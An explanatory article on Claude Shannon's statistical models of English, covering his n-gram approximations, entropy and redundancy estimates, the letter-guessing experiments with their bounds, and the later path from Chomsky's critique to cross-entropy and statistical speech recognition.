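# Claude Shannon's statistical models of English and the roots of language modeling

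## How did Shannon make imitation English from letter and word counts?

Claude Shannon (1916–2001) was an American mathematician and engineer who founded information theory, the mathematical study of measuring, storing and sending messages. He worked at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone system. Two of his papers treat written English as a random process that produces one symbol after another. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he made imitation English from counts of letters and words. In a sequel, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had people guess a text letter by letter and worked out from their guesses how predictable English is. A language model, in today's sense, is a system that assigns probabilities to strings of text, usually one symbol at a time. Chatbots are built on language models, and the processes Shannon ran by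 hand in 1948 were very small ones.

### The engineering problem

Shannon's study of English grew out of telegraphy. He wanted to know how much of a channel, such as time on a wire, a message needs to arrive intact. When all symbols are equally likely, you can find the answer by counting them. A teletype machine had 32 symbols, and five yes-or-no choices can single out one of 32, so each symbol takes five bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon credited the word to his colleague J. W. Tukey.

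In English, E is much more common than Q, and TH is more common than XP. Telegraphers already used such differences to save transmission time. Their code for E was a single dot, while Q, X and Z had long strings of dots and dashes. Commercial codes replaced common words and phrases with groups of four or five letters, and the standard greeting telegrams of the 1940s went further, turning a sentence or two into a short run of numbers. Shannon asked how large such savings could be in principle, and to answer that he needed a mathematical description of whatever produces the messages.

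Shannon's description left out what the messages mean. He wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because the designer of a telegraph cannot know which message a customer will send, and the equipment has to work for every possible message. But he granted that messages frequently have meaning, and in his method meaning can still affect the counts. People write DRINK WATER more often than DRINK GRAVEL because of what the words mean, and a table of word pairs will show the difference without explaining it.

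### Sources and Markov's count

Shannon pictured a source of messages as something that picks symbols one at a time, with probabilities that may depend on the symbols already picked. If they depend only on a limited number of the most recent symbols, the source is a Markov process. Decades later he told an interviewer that he had begun to model information this way in 1940 and did not consider it a difficult step (Price, 1984). The simplest source he could think of was a tossed coin, and the next might be a loaded coin or a die.

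The name honors the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who had tried the idea on literature in 1913. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) describes how he took the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, dropped the spaces and punctuation, and counted 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. He then counted 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, far fewer than the 3,731 or so expected if each letter were independent of the one before. Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language* reports the transition probabilities as 66.3% for a vowel after a consonant and only 12.8% for a vowel after another vowel.

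Markov wanted to make a point in probability theory. A rival, Pavel Nekrasov, had assumed that the law of large numbers (the tendency of averages to settle down over many trials) holds only for independent events, and had built an argument for free will on that assumption. Markov had proved in 1906 that the law also holds for chains of dependent events, and he used Pushkin's text to check the theory against real material. Link notes in *Traces of the Mouth* that Markov made no further comment on what the counts meant for language. There is little sign that the counts guided Shannon, who referred his readers to a 1938 treatise by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet for the mathematics of Markov processes. Hayes remarked in a talk on the subject that, outside Russia, the ideas did not spread through people reading Markov's paper.

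### Measuring uncertainty

Some sources are harder to predict than others, and Shannon wanted a single number for this. He set three requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. With equally likely outcomes it should grow as their number grows. And if someone splits one choice into two successive choices, the uncertainties of the steps, each weighted by how often that step comes up, should add up to the original. Only one kind of formula satisfies all three. With logarithms to base 2 it is

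H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. Shannon called H the entropy, after the quantity of the same form in physics. For a source of text it is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits per symbol. An outcome with probability 1/8 contributes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, whenever it happens, and H is the average of such contributions.

Shannon wrote that the real justification for his definition would lie in what followed from it, and he relied little on the three requirements. In one of his examples, a source picks A, B, C and D independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. If A is written as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, messages average exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, against 2 for a code that ignores the frequencies. Shannon proved more generally that if a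 channel carries C bits per second and a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, an engineer can send symbols at an average rate as close as desired to C/H per second, but never above it. Near-ideal codes generally cause delay because they have to work on long blocks of text at once. The entropy of English, if anyone could find it, would therefore set the limit on how much a telegraph company could save through better coding.

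But letters in English depend on each other, and the entropy calculation has to account for that. Shannon's paper includes an artificial language of three letters, small enough to work through. Each row of this table shows the letter just produced, and the middle columns show the chances of each letter coming next.

| Letter just produced | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Share of all letters |
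|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/27 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 16/27 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 | 2/27 |

A never follows A, and C never follows B. The last column can be calculated from the others. For example, half of all B's and half of all C's are followed by an A, so the frequency of A is half of 16/27 plus half of 2/27, or 9/27. The 60-letter sample that Shannon printed begins ABBABABAB and contains three C's.

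An observer who knows only the alphabet treats the three letters as equally likely, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the observer also knows the shares in the last column, the formula gives 1.25 bits, which is lower because more than half the letters are B's. If the observer knows the transition probabilities and can see the previous letter, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits after an A, 1 bit after a B and 1.36 bits after a C. The average, weighted by how often each letter occurs, is 0.93 bits, which is the entropy of the source.

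Redundancy is one minus the ratio of a source's entropy to the maximum entropy possible with its alphabet. Here it is 1 − 0.93/1.58, or about 41%. Ideal coding into the same three letters would shorten a long text in this language by about 41%.

The same procedure works for English, with longer stretches of the past. A run of n adjacent letters or words is an n-gram, and Shannon called the two- and three-letter cases digrams and trigrams. The n-gram entropy F_N is the average uncertainty about the next letter when the N−1 letters before it are known:

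F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

The letter b stands for a block of N−1 letters, and j for the letter after it. The first factor is how often that block and letter occur together, the second is the chance of j once b has appeared, and the sum runs over all combinations. In the three-letter language, F_1 is 1.25, F_2 is 0.93, and all later values stay at 0.93 because only the previous letter affects the next one. Shannon proved that F_N never rises as N grows, because knowing more of the past cannot increase the average uncertainty, and that it approaches the true entropy of the source. For English, F_N is likely to keep falling for some time, as the block includes more of each word and phrase.

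### Six approximations to English

To illustrate such processes, Shannon built six, each using more of the statistics of English than the last. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space.

| Approximation | What it takes from English | How the sample begins |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | The alphabet only; all 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| First-order | The frequency of each symbol | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
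| Second-order | Digram frequencies | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Third-order | Trigram frequencies | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| First-order word | The frequency of each word | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Second-order word | How often each word follows another | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK |

In the zero-order sample, a space is no more likely than a Z, so the letters form long, unpronounceable strings. Real letter frequencies shorten the strings to roughly the length of words. With digrams, parts of the text become pronounceable and a few short words, such as ARE and BE, appear by chance. The trigram sample includes DEMONSTURES and REPTAGIN, which could pass for words at a glance. Shannon then judged it "easier and better" to switch to whole words than to go on to four-letter sequences. Words chosen independently form a list with no grammar (one stretch reads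 THE TO OF TO). When each word depends on the one before it, phrases begin to form.

Shannon used a book of random numbers for the first two samples, and a table of letter frequencies as well for the second. He could have continued this way with published tables of digrams, trigrams and words, but he found a simpler method that needs no tables. For the digram sample, he opened a book at random, picked a letter on the page and wrote it down. He then opened the book at another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He repeated this step with each new letter. If H follows T in a third of cases, a T found at a random place will be followed by H about a third of the time, so the book can replace a frequency table. For the trigram sample, he searched for the last two letters instead of one. In Scientific American's example, a reader who has written IN looks for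 another IN, finds a space after it, and then looks for an N followed by a space. For the last sample, he searched for a whole word.

The method assumes that any long stretch of text has much the same statistics as any other. Shannon called sources with this property ergodic, and he assumed it in most of the paper. English is only roughly ergodic. A cookbook and a sermon use words at different frequencies, so imitation English made from one would differ from imitation English made from the other. Shannon's own word samples contain MESSAGE, METHOD and LETTERS, which may reflect the books he had available.

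Shannon noticed that the samples resemble English over about twice the range he had built into them. The digram process guarantees only that pairs of letters are plausible, yet four-letter runs from it usually fit into real sentences. The last sample guarantees only plausible pairs of words, but he judged one ten-word run, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", not at all unreasonable. He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would represent a source such as English satisfactorily. His evidence was how six short samples looked, and he chose the best phrase himself. The linguist Noam Chomsky later objected that processes of this type cannot capture English grammar at all.

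Shannon stopped at word pairs because, he wrote, the labor "becomes enormous at the next stage". The number of possible n-grams grows quickly with their length. With 27 symbols there are 729 digrams, 19,683 trigrams, 531,441 runs of four letters and about 282 billion runs of eight. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples. Many of these never occur, but a table still has to cover the ones that do.

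Searching through books avoids the table, but the amount of reading grows in the same way. To find a combination that makes up one part in a thousand of the text, a person has to read about a thousand letters. Rare combinations take longer to find but come up less often, and the two effects cancel, so the average number of letters read per search is about equal to the number of different combinations in use. Each new letter takes about 27 letters of reading for the digram sample and at most 729 for the trigram sample. For runs of four letters, it could approach 19,683, or roughly ten pages of a book. The stage after Shannon's last sample would have required searching for pairs of words, of which English has millions.

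Computers later took over the searching, but the text they generated could end up copying its source. Hayes generated text from an English translation of *Eugene Onegin*. When the program used the five preceding characters to choose the next one, nearly everything it produced was a real word. With seven, it reproduced whole phrases from the poem. A sequence of seven characters may occur only once in a book, so the program can only continue it as the book does.

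### Half of what people write

The 1948 paper also estimates that English as a whole is roughly 50% redundant, over distances of up to about eight letters. Shannon explained that the structure of the language determines half of what people write, and they choose the other half freely. The figure is an average over long texts and does not mean that every second letter is superfluous. He expected redundancy to vary with the kind of English. Basic English, a simplified form with 850 words, is highly redundant, and a passage translated into it gets longer. He placed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* at the other extreme.

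Shannon related the redundancy of a language to crossword puzzles. In a language with no redundancy, any block of letters would be a valid crossword, and with too much redundancy, large puzzles would be impossible. He wrote that the dividing line is 50% if the constraints of the language are fairly haphazard. He left out the calculation, but it is short. With an alphabet of R letters and a redundancy of r, about R^(m(1−r)) of the R^m strings of m letters are reasonable text, so a random string has a chance of about R^(−rm) of being reasonable text. A square grid of m cells must be reasonable text both across and down, which leaves about R^(m(1−2r)) valid grids. That number grows with the grid only if r is below one half. A three-dimensional puzzle must be reasonable text in three directions, which lowers the limit to one third, as Shannon also said.

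Shannon reported that three methods all put the redundancy of English near 50%. One was to calculate the entropy of the successive approximations. In the figures he gave in 1951 for a 26-letter alphabet without spaces, the maximum is 4.70 bits per letter, and F_1, F_2 and F_3 are 4.14, 3.56 and about 3.3. The value for eight letters is 2.3 bits, which gives a redundancy of 51%. He had no frequency tables for anything longer than trigrams, so this value came partly from extending the series, by eye or by rule, well past F_3. F_3 was itself uncertain because the trigram table left out trigrams that cross word boundaries, and he had to correct for them roughly.

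In the second method, Shannon deleted letters from a passage and had someone try to restore them. If a person can restore all the letters when half are missing, the remaining half must have held all the information, so the redundancy is above 50%. This gives only a minimum for the redundancy, not its exact value. The paper has no details of the passages or the people.

The third method depended on "certain known results in cryptography", which Shannon did not spell out in 1948. He already had them, since he told Price that part of the paper came word for word from his then unpublished report on cryptography. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) explains the connection. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), and many of them turn a short intercepted message into something readable. Each further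 letter rules out more keys, and does so faster if the language is more redundant. Only one solution remains after about log₁₀ 26! divided by the redundancy per letter, in decimal digits. Shannon took the redundancy as 0.7 digits, half the maximum of 1.41, and got a threshold of about 30 letters. If the threshold is instead known from experience with ciphers, the same relation gives an estimate of redundancy. This is only a loose check, though, because Shannon gave the logarithm as about 20 when it is closer to 27, which raises the threshold to 38 letters.

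All of this concerns structure within about eight letters, little more than a long word. Grammar and subject matter create patterns over much longer stretches of text. When Shannon found a way to include up to 100 letters of context, he raised his estimate of the redundancy of English to roughly 75%.

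## How did Shannon measure how predictable English is?

Shannon used a person in place of a frequency table in his 1951 paper because the published tables stopped at trigrams. With the space counted as a 27th symbol, the maximum entropy F_0 is log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits. Frequencies from the tables gave lower values of 4.03, 3.32 and 3.1 bits for F_1, F_2 and F_3.

### Where the tables stop

Shannon used word frequencies to extend his estimate a little further. THE makes up about 7.1% of the words in English text and OF about 3.4%. The nth most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n, a type of formula that the linguist George Zipf had found to fit many languages. The probabilities would add up to more than one if the formula continued indefinitely, so Shannon cut it off at the 8,727th word. He calculated an entropy of 11.82 bits per word, or about 2.14 bits per symbol, since an average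 word has 4.5 letters and a space after it. He took this to correspond roughly to F_5 or F_6.

The arithmetic looks wrong, though. If you add up the formula directly, the probabilities reach one at about the 12,370th word, and the entropy is 9.7 bits per word, or about 1.8 bits per symbol. The guessing experiments do not depend on the word entropy.

Longer letter tables were unreliable as well as large, because a sequence must occur many times before its count gives a good estimate of its probability, even if a computer does the counting. If a long sequence occurs only once in the sample, its last letter looks certain, and English seems more predictable than it is. According to Schürmann and Grassberger, simple counting usually fails at three to four letters for written English.

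Shannon wrote that anyone who speaks a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". People use this knowledge when they correct a misprint or finish someone else's sentence. They cannot write down the probabilities, but they can guess the next letter, so Shannon could count how often they were right.

### Guessing letter by letter

In the simplest experiment, the subject had one guess for each letter or space in an unfamiliar passage. After a wrong guess, Shannon supplied the correct answer, and the subject continued with all the text so far written out. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. For example, in the phrase "a small oblong reading lamp on the desk", the subject missed the D of DESK and then guessed the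 other three letters correctly.

Shannon did not name the subject in the paper, but he thanked his wife, Mary E. Shannon, and B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work. Gleick (2011), in a history of information, writes that the guesser was Mary Shannon, known as Betty, and that the passage came from a Raymond Chandler book, *Pickup on Noon Street*. According to *Claude Shannon*, the Morven museum's account of his life, she had earlier worked at Bell Labs as a "computer", one of the mostly female staff who did calculations for the mathematicians and engineers.

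A second version of the game gave more information per letter. The subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down how many guesses each letter took. He called this record the reduced text. This time the passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The R of REVERSE took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the subject got the E, R and S after the V on the first try. Of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 on the first try, 8 on the second and 3 on the third. Only 8 took more than five guesses. Shannon considered this typical of a good subject reading ordinary literary English, and reported that scores were generally somewhat poorer for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

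### The identical twin

Shannon argued that the reduced text, a string of numbers that are mostly 1s, contains all the information in the original passage. He imagined that the subject has a twin who is "mathematically, not just biologically identical", and so makes the same guesses in the same situation. The twin sees only the reduced text. If the first number is 1, the twin's first guess is the first letter. If the next number is 5, the twin makes five guesses for the second letter and keeps the fifth. At every step the twin knows as much of the passage as the subject did, so the twin makes the same guesses and recovers the whole text.

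This turns any predictor into a compressor. The sender's predictor converts letters to numbers, and an identical predictor at the other end converts them back. There are as many numbers as letters, so the saving comes from how the sender writes the numbers. Suppose the sender writes 1 as the single digit 0, and any other number as a 1 followed by five binary digits that identify it. The motorcycle passage then takes 79 + 23 × 6, or 217 binary digits, compared with 510 for a plain five-digit code for each symbol. Even this crude code saves space because the predictor has used the complicated rules about which letters follow which to turn the passage into mostly 1s.

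Real twins would not work, so Shannon suggested that the subject go through every possible run of preceding letters once and list guesses for each. The sender and receiver could then both use the list. He assumed that good prediction needs only a fairly small number of preceding letters, but even with seven, the list would have more than ten billion entries. In *Entropy of English text*, Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998) used a learning program as the twin. After training on 10,592 sequences of 32 characters from a novel, it could not make good guesses in any of the test cases. With only three letters of context and 86,004 examples, it did slightly better than a person given the same task.

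### The main experiment

Shannon took 100 random 15-letter samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* to find out how much each additional letter of context helps. The subject started each sample with no context and guessed each letter until it was right. This gave Shannon 100 results for each amount of context, from zero to 14 known letters. In a similar test, the subject knew roughly 100 letters and guessed only the next one.

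The subject could consult tables of letters, digrams and trigrams, a table of common first letters, a list of common words and a dictionary. For the first two positions, Shannon calculated the best possible scores from frequency tables instead of using the subject's guesses. With no preceding letters known, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18.2% of the time, and the second is E. Knowing one preceding letter raises the success rate of the first guess to 29.2%. In the experiment, the subject's first guess was right 47% of the time with three letters known and 80% of the time with about 100.

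Shannon also tried the game backward. The subject saw a stretch of text and guessed the letter before it, then the one before that. This felt much harder, but 66 of 101 first guesses were right, compared with 70 of 101 going forward. In theory, the two directions are equally hard for a perfect guesser. F_N is the uncertainty about a block of N letters minus the uncertainty about a block of N−1, and neither quantity changes if you read every block from right to left. The small gap in scores could be due to chance or to how little practice people have at reading backward.

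### From guesses to bits

To relate counts of guesses to entropy, Shannon defined an ideal predictor, which guesses the possible next letters in order of their true probability, starting with the most likely. An extra letter of context can't make this predictor worse, since it could always ignore that letter. Shannon also proved that no other reversible letter-by-letter translation using the same context concentrates more of the text in its few most common symbols.

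Let q_i be the share of letters that take exactly i guesses. Shannon proved that the n-gram entropy lies between two values that depend only on these shares:

Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The expression on the right is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the numbers in the reduced text. In any context, each possible next letter corresponds to exactly one number of guesses, so uncertainty about the letter is the same as uncertainty about the number. F_N is therefore the average uncertainty about the number for someone who can see the context. Someone who knows only how common each number is overall is at least that uncertain. The upper bound holds even for bad guessers, as long as they never repeat a guess.

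Shannon's diagram of an example makes the lower bound easier to see. Suppose 60% of letters take one guess, 20% take two, 5% each take three and four, and 2.5% each take five, six, seven and eight. The entropy formula gives an upper bound of 1.87 bits. Shannon drew the shares as side-by-side columns, forming a descending staircase, and cut the staircase horizontally into layers.

| Layer covers guesses | Height of layer | Share of all letters | Bits if all its guesses are equally likely | Contribution |
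|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

The contributions add up to 1.10 bits, which is the lower bound. The proof starts with a single context, where the possible next letters are ranked from most to least likely. Their probabilities also form a staircase, which can be cut into layers in the same way. Knowing which layer the next letter came from would, on average, reduce your uncertainty or leave it unchanged. The remaining uncertainty would be log₂ i bits for a layer i letters wide. Adding up these layers over all contexts gives exactly the layers in the table, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1.10 bits. The entropy is the average uncertainty without knowing the layer, so it must be at least 1.10 bits.

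Two different languages could produce the numbers in this example. In one, the most likely letter at every position has a 60% chance, the second most likely has a 20% chance, and so on, and the entropy is 1.87 bits. In the other, the next letter is certain 40% of the time, an even choice between two letters 30% of the time, and an even choice among four or eight letters the rest of the time. The ideal predictor scores the same in both, but the second language has an entropy of 1.10 bits. The number of guesses shows a letter's rank but not how much its probability differed from the others'. Later experimenters had people bet on letters to recover some of that information.

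### The estimate for English

The bounds that Shannon calculated for *Jefferson the Virginian* fall as the context grows, though not smoothly. These are some of his results:

| Letters known | Right at first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
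| 6 | 48% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| About 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

From the last row, Shannon concluded that statistical effects over distances of up to 100 letters reduce the entropy of ordinary literary English to something like one bit per letter, with a redundancy of roughly 75%. The bounds allow a redundancy of about 73% to 87%, so his estimate was cautious. He thought the redundancy might be higher if the estimate included structure across paragraphs and chapters, but warned that over longer distances the numbers become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

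Part of the increase from his 1948 figure of 50% comes from counting the space as a character, since the earlier figure covered only the 26 letters. Readers can nearly always tell where the spaces go in running text, so including them makes the text longer but adds almost no information. By Shannon's conversion, his old estimate of 2.3 bits per letter, based on eight-letter blocks, becomes about 1.9 bits per character with the space included, or 60% redundancy. The remaining 15 points or so come from the longer context and the new method.

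### How far to trust it

The samples were small. The true F_N cannot rise as N grows, but the upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject knows a sixth letter, then falls to 1.8 with a seventh. With two letters known, the upper bound of 3.0 is slightly below the 3.1 bits that Shannon got from the trigram table, though that figure was also uncertain. In a test of 100 letters, a score of 80 has a standard error of four, so another set of passages from the same book could easily have given 75 or 85.

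Letters that took many guesses were a bigger problem, because there were few of them. Shannon smoothed these counts before he calculated the bounds. With three letters known, he kept the counts of 47, 18 and 14 for letters that took one, two and three guesses, and spread the other 21 letters evenly over guesses 4 to 20. The way these counts are handled affects the bounds. When Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, recalculated the 100-letter bounds from the raw counts, he got 0.65 and 1.24 bits. A different smoothing, which he called somewhat crude, gave 0.68 and 1.43 bits.

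Most of the evidence comes from one book, *Jefferson the Virginian*, and, as far as anyone has reported, one reader. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, found that this book is easier to predict than some others. Their compression program needed 2.01 bits per character for it and 2.24 for Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. They also quote the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, who objected that Shannon's text was "much too short" and that nobody can establish that a text represents English as a whole. Nobody can repeat the test on the same passages, because Shannon did not record which ones he used.

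The estimate depends at least as much on the reader. Moradi and colleagues asked eight educated people to guess the 32nd letter of the same 100 passages from an engineering textbook, and the upper bounds on entropy ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 bits. If the tables and dictionary helped the reader guess, they brought the upper bound closer to the true entropy without making it invalid. But because the reader had them, the result doesn't measure what a speaker knows unaided.

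Shannon also had no data between 14 known letters and about 100, so he could not tell where in that range the improvement happened. Moradi and colleagues describe a follow-up by Burton and Licklider, who used ten novels, each with a different reader, and gave readers up to about 10,000 letters of context. Knowing more than 32 letters gave no clear benefit. Moradi and colleagues found the same limit in their own experiment and presented both results as evidence against Shannon. The results conflict with his less than they suggest, since all of the improvement he saw could have come within the first 32 letters.

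The lower bound has a different weakness. Shannon proved it only for an ideal predictor, but his subject was a person, and a poor enough guesser can break the bound. For example, a text that repeats ABABAB forever has zero entropy. But someone who ignores the pattern and always guesses A first and B second will need one guess half the time and two guesses the other half, so the formula gives a lower bound of one bit.

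Shannon saw the problem and replied that two errors work in opposite directions. Imperfect guessing can raise the calculated value. The second error arises because the lower bound equals the true entropy only if all the possible next letters in every context are equally likely. In English they plainly are not, so for an ideal predictor the bound would be well below the true entropy. "Some rough calculations", which he did not print, indicated that the second effect more than offset the first. He was "reasonably confident of both bounds apart from sampling errors". Moradi and colleagues cite a later analysis by Maixner that supports him in practice. It includes a proof that the bound can fail outside ideal conditions, but only if the subject is exceptionally bad at predicting a quite unusual type of language.

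Even if both bounds hold, the true value could be anywhere between them. To estimate where it falls, Mahoney had a compression program play the guessing game. The program gives each character an explicit probability, so he could calculate both the bounds and the exact number of bits it needed. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the exact value was 86% of the way from the lower bound to the upper with one character of context, and 66% with five. On Hardy's novel, it fell from 91% to 63% as the program processed more text. Better prediction seems to bring the true value closer to the lower bound, perhaps because some letters become nearly certain while others remain hard to predict. Mahoney assumed that this trend continues with people, putting their value below 60%, and concluded that English has an entropy of about 1.1 bits per character or less. His program used no knowledge of words or grammar,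 so applying its results to human readers is a guess, though a reasonable one.

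## How did predicting the next symbol become the way to train language models?

Shannon's subjects ranked the possible next letters without having to say how likely each one was. A language model gives every possible next symbol a probability, so its predictions can be scored more strictly.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the next symbol from a source is A, B or C, with true chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a model gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For each symbol that arrives, the model's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave that symbol. That is 2 bits for an A or a B and 1 bit for a C, and low scores are better. The average score, weighted by the true chances, is the cross-entropy:

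H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. In this example, the cross-entropy is 1.75 bits and the entropy of the source is 1.5 bits. Perplexity is two raised to the cross-entropy, or about 3.4, so the model does as badly as if it faced 3.4 equally likely choices. Because it misjudges the probability of the common symbol, it does worse than a model that gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3, which would have a perplexity of 3.

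The scores are also code lengths. Someone who trusted the model would write C as 0, A as 10 and B as 11, using an average of 1.75 binary digits per symbol. The best code gives the single digit to A and averages 1.5. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, describe cross-entropy this way, as the code length that results from encoding a source while mistakenly assuming that the model describes it perfectly.

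No model can bring the cross-entropy below the entropy. The gap between them is

H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The proof uses an inequality: the natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1. With x = q/p, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which equals Σ q − Σ p, or zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Reversing the sign shows that the gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the model has every probability right. The gap, 0.25 bits in the example, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who wrote about it in 1951.

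Nobody knows the true probabilities of symbols in English, but you can average a model's scores over a real text instead, because symbols appear there at close to their true probabilities. Church and Mercer stress that the model must be fitted on one sample and tested on another. A model looks better than it is when tested on the text that supplied its probabilities.

### What guessing leaves out

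Suppose only two letters can come next. One predictor gives them probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 99% and 1%, so both guess the same letter. Under cross-entropy, the first predictor's loss is about one bit whichever letter comes. The second's loss is 0.01 bits if the letter it favors comes and 6.6 bits if the other does. The second predictor's average loss is therefore much lower than the first's if the favored letter comes 99% of the time, but much higher if it comes half the time.

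Shannon described the game without the term cross-entropy, but his upper bound is exactly the cross-entropy of a model based on the subject's guesses. The model always gives the first guess a probability equal to the share of all letters that took one guess, the second guess the share that took two, and so on. By Church and Mercer's standard, the bound has a small flaw because Shannon took the shares from the same hundred letters that he scored, which tends to make the result a little too low.

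### Colorless green ideas

According to Church and Mercer, statistical work on language peaked in the 1950s and then lost favor, partly because of Noam Chomsky's book *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He assumed that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. But English speakers accept the first as grammatical, though meaningless, and reject the second, so Chomsky concluded that frequency cannot explain grammar.

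Chomsky also had an explanation for samples like Shannon's in a 1956 paper, which Kornai quotes at length in *The counterrevolutionary*. Chomsky granted that n-gram output looks more like English as n grows, but he attributed this to longer and longer stretches being copied from the text used for the counts, as happened when Hayes's program reproduced phrases of Pushkin.

Chomsky's other argument was that an n-gram process can't handle the structure of English. Such a process has a finite number of states, one for each stretch of past text it can distinguish. But English clauses can sit inside each other. "The dog barked" can become "The dog the cat scratched barked", and then "The dog the cat the boy owned scratched barked". Each noun needs a verb, so the process has to track how many verbs are still due, and it can't do this for every depth of nesting with a finite number of states. The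 computer scientist Peter Norvig gives a simpler case for chains of words in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. "She never fiddles" needs a different verb form from "I never fiddle", but with enough repetitions of "ever" before the verb, the subject is too far back for the chain to use.

The mathematics is right, but the nesting argument assumes that sentences hardly anyone can follow still count as English. Most readers will have struggled with the example of the dog, the cat and the boy. Chomsky defended the argument by separating what speakers know from what they manage in practice. Kornai, a hostile critic who accuses Chomsky of a "disinformation campaign" against information theory, considers that defense a patch. Even Chomsky and his coauthor George Miller allowed in 1958 that such processes suited the needs of communication engineers.

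For two decades, researchers mostly wrote rules by hand. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) cites SHRDLU, which carried out typed commands in a simulated world of blocks, and LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks. Such programs took a lot of work to build and often failed on wording that their programmers had not foreseen.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that the argument from the green ideas assumes a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. This is true if the model's probabilities are just counts divided by totals, but smoothing adjusts the counts so that unseen combinations get some probability. I. J. Good had published one such method in 1953, which he owed partly to Alan Turing.

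Pereira then tried the two strings on a small model of word pairs:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c)

The model uses the previous word to calculate the probabilities of 16 classes, and each class has its own probabilities for the next word. The training procedure works out the classes from newspaper text without any labels. "Green ideas" can then get a reasonable probability even if it never occurred in that text, as long as words used like "green" often come before words used like "ideas". For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model needs about 320,000 probabilities, while a full table of word pairs needs 100 million. The model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the same words in reverse order.

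Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so Norvig repeated the test with books from 1800 to 1954 and a cruder model without word classes. The sentence was still about 10,000 times more likely than the same words in reverse order. Chomsky was also wrong to assume that no part of the sentence had ever been used in English. Kornai found "ideas sleep" in a book from 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one from 1932.

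This refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. But probability still isn't a test of grammar, because a long, odd, correct sentence can easily be less likely than a short, common mistake. Norvig concedes that chains of words cannot model all of English, that engineering success is not the goal of science, and that people have some innate capacity for language. But he disputes that the limits of word chains apply to probabilistic models in general. Tree-shaped grammars can have probabilities too, and a grammar without probabilities is the special case in which they are all 0 or 1. In 2011 Chomsky made a different complaint, that the field "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", which better predictions alone don't answer.

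### Speech recognition at IBM

The statistical approach came back through speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek studied information theory at MIT, where he sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics until his adviser objected. In his 2009 prize talk, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalled that he went to IBM for a summer job in 1972 and within weeks was offered the job of running its new speech group. By his account, IBM feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and speech recognition seemed likely to need a lot of computing power.

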